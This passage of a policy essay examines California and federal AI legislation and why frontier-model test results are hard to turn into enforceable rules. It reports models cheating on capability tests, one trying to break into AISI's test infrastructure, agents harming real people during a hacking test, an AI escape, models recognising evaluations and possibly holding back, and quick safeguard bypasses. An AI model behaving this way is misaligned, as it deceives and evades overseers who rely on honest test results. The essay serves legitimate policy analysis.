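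The prospect of a job can influence auditors as much as fees do. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and join the company days later. The law does bar people from auditing work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. Few people know how to test frontier models, and a longer ban on joining audited companies might discourage some of them from becoming auditors. But the companies can pay far more than most auditing organisations can, so the lack of a longer ban is a serious weakness.

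### What the auditor gets to see

An independent auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the company controls the evidence. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* reports that the research group METR had "limited access" to information about OpenAI's models in a 2024 evaluation. METR also had limited access when it studied the Hugging Face attack.

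Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 gives auditors a right of access. AB 1405 requires them to disclose material gaps in their access, which should at least stop a company from presenting a superficial check as a thorough one. An auditor testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would need a version that does not refuse, enough time to learn how to get good answers from it, and the company's own test results. An auditor investigating an escape would need complete activity logs.

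Companies have a fair reason to limit some of this access, since anyone who can use an unprotected model could misuse it or have their password stolen. Companies could let auditors work on the company's secure computers instead of giving them a copy. State-assigned evaluators inside the company could easily work this way, but they would also need a clear right to tell the state what they found.

### Certification and lawsuits

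The first version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later draft, described in an analysis by the California Assembly, would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones. The final law includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

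Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier. A certificate would have been most valuable to a developer when the certifier had missed a danger that killed someone, because the victim's family would have had no claim against the developer.

Under the law as signed, an audit that follows one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Suppose a family sues over a suicide, and the chatbot's maker shows that an IVO audited it six months earlier. The jury can count this in the company's favour. The family can answer that the audit covered only short conversations, or that the company has since changed the model. The rule seems fair, but it gives companies little reason to pay for a voluntary audit, especially since a bad result could help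 anyone who sues. If California wants companies to use IVOs, it will probably have to require them to.

### What evidence should an emergency order need?

Newsweek reports that AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. Bauer-Kahan's office describes the orders as a way to contain a critical safety incident or to obtain information about one, which suggests that an incident must already have happened. But Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the state could shut models down "if the risks are too high". That could cover a model that disables a simulated hospital network in a test but has never attacked a real one.

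Officials who see an agent inside another company's computers have direct evidence of a danger. A test result only helps them predict one, so they have to compare the harm an order might prevent with the harm it would do. If suspending a model costs its users and developer $100 million a day, and officials fear an attack that would kill 1,000 people, the comparison could look like this:

probability of the attack × value of preventing 1,000 deaths > $100 million × days of suspension

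US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, so preventing 1,000 deaths would be worth about $13 billion. At that value, a three-day suspension would be worthwhile if the probability of the attack were above about 2.3%, and a 60-day suspension if it were above about 46%.

These figures assume that the order would prevent the attack. If the attackers already had their own copy of the model, shutting down the developer's servers would not stop them. The suspension could also cause deaths if, for example, ambulance dispatchers relied on the model. Even with other numbers, though, officials can reasonably order a short suspension on weak evidence, and should need much better evidence to extend it. A law could make an order lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it.

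The order could also be narrow, like California's freeway ban on Waymo's driverless cars. During the Hugging Face attack, the state could have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests without taking ChatGPT away from hundreds of millions of people.

### Objections from industry

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, it argued that there were no objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". A supporter replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. That comparison is limited because accountants have agreed rules for measuring a company's profits, while no such rules exist for measuring how dangerous a model is. Under the final law, auditors must use widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".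 The later start date gives the state time to develop standards, but the Chamber's objection will still be right in 2029 if the working groups fail to produce them.

Cost is also an issue. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the registry. Placing evaluators inside every large developer would presumably cost the state or the companies more. That is small compared with the $100 million a year that a company would have to spend on frontier research for AB 1 to treat it as large.

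Some companies would prefer no new rules. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes founders and investors in San Francisco celebrating the White House's hands-off approach. Self-regulation lets companies adapt quickly, and they disclosed many of the summer's incidents without a clear legal duty to do so. But they also decided what to disclose and when, and a company with a worse incident might have hidden it.

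Critics of AI rules often say the largest companies favour such rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 place their meaningful restrictions only on frontier companies, and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This reply is convincing for AB 1, but less so for a limit on research as a share of computing power, because a company with many paying customers has more total computing power and could do more research under the same limit than a newer rival.

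The industry is also divided. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly welcomed the bills, though they do not speak for their companies. According to Newsweek, Microsoft has called on governments to evaluate advanced models and set legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

### Federal proposals that could override the states

Congress could prevent California from enforcing much of this. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set up a federal framework and override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that the override would end three years after the draft became law. Nobody has formally introduced the whole draft.

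The override would probably not affect laws about how people use AI, such as crisis protocols for chatbots. AB 1's power to suspend training and SB 27's limits on research are much more clearly about development. SB 53 and the Illinois audits would be harder to classify, because they regulate developers but also cover finished models. The affected companies would have a strong incentive to ask a court to decide.

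Obernolte and Trahan have introduced one part of their draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require large frontier developers to have independent audits and publish transparency reports. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

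Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would give the Commerce Department powers over frontier models, with a trigger of 50 casualties. If the casualties must already have happened, the department could not act on a test result or on an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If a credible risk of 50 casualties is enough, the department could act in time, but it would face the same problems of proof as a court applying SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A federal order could at least cover the whole country, whereas a developer might respond to a Californian order by moving its training to another state.

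A single national law would also spare companies from following several sets of audit rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws already share core priorities, and that their main elements are an inspiration for a possible federal bill. According to Newsroom America, Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's recommendations or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could still set stricter rules. Overriding the states is easier to defend if Congress requires equally strong checks at the same time. If the Great American AI Act passed in mid-2027 without such checks, California could not put its own evaluators inside AI companies until mid-2030.

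## Why test results are hard to turn into enforceable rules

Few laws on lethal harm from AI specify a test, a failing score and what happens to a system that fails. The table compares the nine cases on these points.

| Case | Harm counted | What triggers a duty | Who tests | Consequence of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety or rights, including a single death | A listed use, or a role in a regulated product | The provider and, for many products, an outside body | The provider may not sell the system, once the rules apply |
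| US medical devices | Illness, injury or death of a patient | A medical purpose | The maker, whose results the regulator reviews | The regulator can refuse authorisation |
| US driverless cars | Crashes, injuries and deaths | A crash, a suspected defect or a state permit | Mostly the company | A recall, or loss of a state permit |
| Chatbots and suicide in California | Suicide and self-harm | Offering a companion chatbot, or an injury that leads to a lawsuit | The company, outside researchers and child-safety auditors | Nothing fixed, though a jury may consider the result |
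| Autonomous weapons | Unlawful harm to civilians and surrendering or wounded soldiers | Developing or acquiring a new weapon | The armed forces that want it | The state should restrict or reject it, but no outside body checks |
| US state frontier laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | 10^26 operations and, for most duties, $500 million in revenue | The developer | None, unless the developer breaks its own framework |
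| EU systemic-risk models | Large-scale harm, with no minimum number of deaths | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The developer and outside evaluators | The Commission can order changes, a restriction or a recall |
| Anthropic's biological thresholds | Catastrophic damage from a weapon | A capability threshold that the company wrote | The company, with outside specialists | Safeguards that the company chose |
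| California's AI auditors | Whatever the audited law covers | A legal duty to have an audit, or the company's own choice | Private auditors | None under the auditor laws, though the proposed AB 1 would allow suspension |

In nearly every case, the organisation that wants to sell or use the system runs the tests or pays for them. Regulators have rarely agreed to a pass mark in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration did so for retrained versions of the Rapid VO stroke detector, as did the UN for automated lane keeping. Each product does one job, and a tester can see whether it has done it.

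The cases differ most in how much harm they cover, from one patient's death to more than 50 victims in a single incident. Laws aimed at mass casualties depend most on tests, because there are no past incidents to count, but they also give developers the most freedom to decide what a bad result is.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Laws on lethal harm concern real deaths, but testers have to work with approximations of the events that lead to them. In one public test of hacking ability, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues consider it the best public stand-in for the skills that companies' cyber thresholds describe, but it does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. A model that finishes all 32 steps might still fail against a hospital whose staff notice the intrusion.

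Scores can also depend on details that have little to do with danger, such as how a request is phrased. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research that slightly changed the form of harmful requests but kept their meaning. Leading language models switched between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. If a law capped harmful replies at 5%, the same model might pass with one set of phrasings and fail with another.

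### Effort and updates

A report that testers could not get past a model's safeguards means little unless it includes how long they tried. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described how the institute took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models, and several hours for the next. A one-hour test would have failed the older models and passed the newer ones, although the testers eventually got past both.

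Scores can also be too high. AISI has caught models cheating in tests of their abilities, and treats the number of attempts it detected as a minimum. One hacking test was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, and the model tried to get into AISI's own test infrastructure instead. A company whose high score counted against it could argue, perhaps correctly, that its model had cheated.

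Even an accurate test result describes only the version of the model that was tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment in which two successive Anthropic models had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. A regulator who had only the older figure would have overestimated how often the newer model cheated. The law therefore has to define which updates require a new test. Testing every small change would be slow and expensive, but a company allowed to decide which updates need testing would have an incentive to classify them all as minor.

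### Models that recognise tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) described pre-release tests of frontier models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

That figure comes from one model in one test. It also counts every run in which the model considered the possibility, even if it did not conclude that it was in a test or change its behaviour. How often a model considers a possibility can be very different from how often it concludes that the possibility is true. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an AISI study of an earlier incident, found that most models often considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated, but all of them except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real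 than that they were simulated.

Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. The AISI study points out that a model may misbehave more if it thinks its actions have no real effects, and less if it realises that the test is about its conduct. Experiments so far have produced mixed results:

- At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially.
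- In peralice's experiment, one added line told the models that the task measured their behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.
- Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how its behaviour changed.

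Evaluators can't solve the problem by looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

In a legal dispute, a company could dismiss a bad test result because the model thought the scenario was fake, and a regulator could doubt a good result because the model knew it was being watched. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

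A test may sometimes produce no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. A law that required such an assessment before release would also have to specify what happens when no qualified evaluator is willing to give one.

### Legal challenges

A company can argue that a law's requirements were unclear. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is. The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in 2012, when it set aside findings of indecency against the Fox and ABC television networks because the regulator had not given them fair notice of its rules.

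Lawmakers can ask private experts to supply the missing detail, but US courts limit how much power lawmakers can give them. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law under which a private organisation wrote safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules. Congress then gave the commission that power, and another appeals court upheld the amended law. State courts have their own versions of this limit, so California would face less legal risk if its agency made the final decision on any standard its working groups recommend.

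In the EU, private bodies write harmonised standards, and the main dispute has been over whether the public can read them. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the European Commission had to release four standards, three of them on toys, because they were part of EU law. AI standards that contain pass marks would presumably have to be public too, though the test questions could stay secret.

Companies can also challenge disclosure rules as compelled speech. In August 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make online services write reports on the risk of children seeing harmful content. The next month, the same court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. US courts are more tolerant of rules that require purely factual and uncontroversial information. A developer would therefore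 find it harder to challenge a rule that made it report test results, such as 12 successes in 50 attempts, than one that made it publish its opinion of how dangerous its model is.

Companies can also resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets. In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. A 1984 Supreme Court case suggests a partial answer. The court held that pesticide safety data could be protected property, but that a company had no claim if it submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A state can also let companies send results to a regulator in confidence, although outsiders then can't check the regulator's work.

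### Too few testers, with too little access

Regulators need people who can tell whether a company's test was sound, and the EU AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people in its evaluation unit. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts, but is wary of relying on private testers. Testers may be too lenient if they are paid by the companies they test. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top grades.

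Even a well-staffed government body can temporarily lose its ability to test. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. After tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, AISI announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. If a law had required those tests before release, developers might have had to wait until then, or a government might have had to waive the requirement.

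Outside testers may also never see the most capable models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that outside tests that begin when a company plans a public release can miss models meant only for internal use. Placing evaluators inside the company would help. Lorica reports that Anthropic has begun giving researchers from the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's, but the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it.

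### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose that, before testing, a public authority set an acceptable failure rate and define the conditions the test covers. For a car's emergency braking system, these could include glare, scratched lenses and ordinary sensor noise. The developer would then have to show statistically that its system fails no more often than the authority allows. Aviation already works somewhat like this, with a limit of one failure per billion hours for the most critical functions.

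The test starts with an image that the system recognises correctly, such as one of a pedestrian. A program makes many slightly altered copies and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer on each. If these scores follow a bell curve, the program can estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. It repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the total is below the authority's limit.

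The authority can divide the limit among different conditions, weighted by how common they are. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 images, or 0.1%:

| Condition | Share of images | Failure rate | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Glare | 10% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Scratched lens | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Total | | | 0.09% |

The system passes. But if 5% of images came from scratched lenses, the total would be 0.12% and the same system would fail. So the developer and the authority could argue about how often lenses get scratched, even if they agreed on every test result.

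A more serious problem is the number of images. Levy and Perl calculate the margin of error with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which gives:

images = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

Here *t* is the margin of error and *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong. The margin must be smaller than the limit, or no system could pass. For a margin of one in 1,000 and 99% confidence, the developer needs about 2.3 million images, which a computer can handle. For a margin of one in a billion, the limit in Levy and Perl's braking example, the developer needs about 2.3 × 10^18 images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures instead would take about 4.6 billion images without a mistake. That is still a lot, just as proving a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

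The braking example has two other gaps. The limit is set per hour of driving, but the test measures failures per image, and a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. The test also uses only images that the system classifies correctly. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 in perfect conditions could still get an excellent score on the other 99, so the authority would have to count those misses separately.

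Levy and Perl also acknowledge that they did not test a real braking system and that the certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside those tested. The method is less reliable for language models, because the scores often do not follow a bell curve when the test adds typing errors. In one such check, its estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value, but that error is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

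The method seems most useful for products with one clear job and a moderate limit on failures, such as the detector that stops a robot's arm. The EU's delayed harmonised standards could set a public limit for such products. Levy and Perl also separate measuring how often a machine fails, which engineers can do, from deciding how many failures are acceptable, which is a public choice. That separation would be valuable even if an authority never used their statistics.

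### A common minimum for frontier developers

Failure rates are less helpful when a model does what its user asks and the user is a criminal. For these dangers, Anterola and colleagues want to convert companies' differing thresholds into a shared minimum, along with a shared way to measure it. A company could set a stricter threshold but not a weaker one. They estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack as:

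expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the difference between this figure with and without AI. The estimate is then adjusted for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, access limited to vetted customers counts as less, and a downloadable model can count as more because users can remove its safeguards.

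For example, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of one type a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $125 million to $225 million. With a minimum threshold of $100 million in added harm, the developer would need extra safeguards before releasing the model to the public. If the developer gave access only to vetted customers, and the added harm was multiplied by 0.2 to account for that, the result would be $25 million, which is below the threshold.

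A small disagreement about the success rate can reverse this result. If the rate with AI were 2.5% instead of 3%, the model would add only $87.5 million and stay below the threshold. No current test can measure the success rate of real attacks to within half a percentage point. Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative, and their evidence is weakest on how much the form of release matters. Even the current harm from cybercrime is very uncertain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

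The formula also adds up a year's attacks, while California's SB 53 counts each incident separately. A model could therefore exceed the minimum without posing a catastrophic risk under that law.

For biological weapons, which could kill far more people, the method produces a list of missing evidence instead of a threshold. For AI that automates AI research, the proposed minimum depends on whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress. Anterola and colleagues find that this minimum already covers what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe in their policies.

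This proposal could make audits more useful now, though it is not ready to be used to decide whether a company may release a model. An auditor could ask each developer for its estimates of attempts, success and harm, and publish the differences. If one company assumed a tenth as many attacks as its competitors, it would have to explain why. As Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could enforce the minimum without an oversight body with the power to audit and penalise companies.

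### Drafting a rule

A legislature that wanted to prevent attacks on hospitals might start with this sentence:

> No developer may release a frontier model if an evaluation shows that it can disable a hospital's computer network.

A developer could contest almost every part of it. It might run an easy test of its own, or argue that one success in 1,000 attempts doesn't show that the model "can" do anything. The legislature could answer both objections by naming the test and the failing score:

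> No developer may release a frontier model that disables the agency's test network in 10 or more of 50 attempts.

With these numbers, the test would catch most of the dangerous models. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail about 96% of the time, one with a rate of 20% would fail about half the time, and one with a rate of 10% would fail by bad luck only about 2.5% of the time. The developer could still object that the test network is easier to attack than a real hospital's. The developer should have to raise that objection when the agency designs the network, with hospitals' security staff taking part, so that it can't reopen the question after every bad result.

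The tester's effort also needs a limit. A tester with unlimited time might eventually get past any safeguards, and one with only an hour might not make a serious attempt. The agency could publish a fixed allowance of time and computing power for each attempt. It should also assign the tester, as California would under AB 1. The agency would then confirm the result itself and order the developer to hold the release, so that no private body had the final say.

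A developer that fails might simply ask for another test. A model with a true success rate of 20% has a 44% chance of passing each time, and an 83% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Lowering the limit to five successes on any retest would reduce its chance of passing that retest to about 5%. A developer that had really fixed the problem would still pass easily. The rule also has to cover updates, or a developer could pass with a weak model and then improve it:

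> A developer may not release a frontier model, or change a released model's weights, tools or safeguards, if the new version disables the agency's test network in 10 or more of 50 attempts. An agency-assigned tester makes the attempts, using the published allowance of time and computing. The ban lasts until a retest produces five or fewer successes.

The agency could publish a list of minor updates that don't require a new test. It should not accept a developer's excuse that the model thought the network was simulated, because the rule is about what the model can do, and the test showed that it can do it. A low score is harder to trust, since the model may have held back. Passing therefore should not count as proof of safety or protect the developer from lawsuits, and the agency should be able to order another test if the records suggest that the model was not trying.

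Because the test would produce a number that the developer could send to the agency in confidence, challenges based on compelled speech or trade secrets would be weaker. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download might still argue that the rule censors it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might extend that protection to a model's weights, but the government could reasonably reply that the rule does not depend on any idea the weights express and applies only to models that have repeatedly shut down a copy of a hospital's network.
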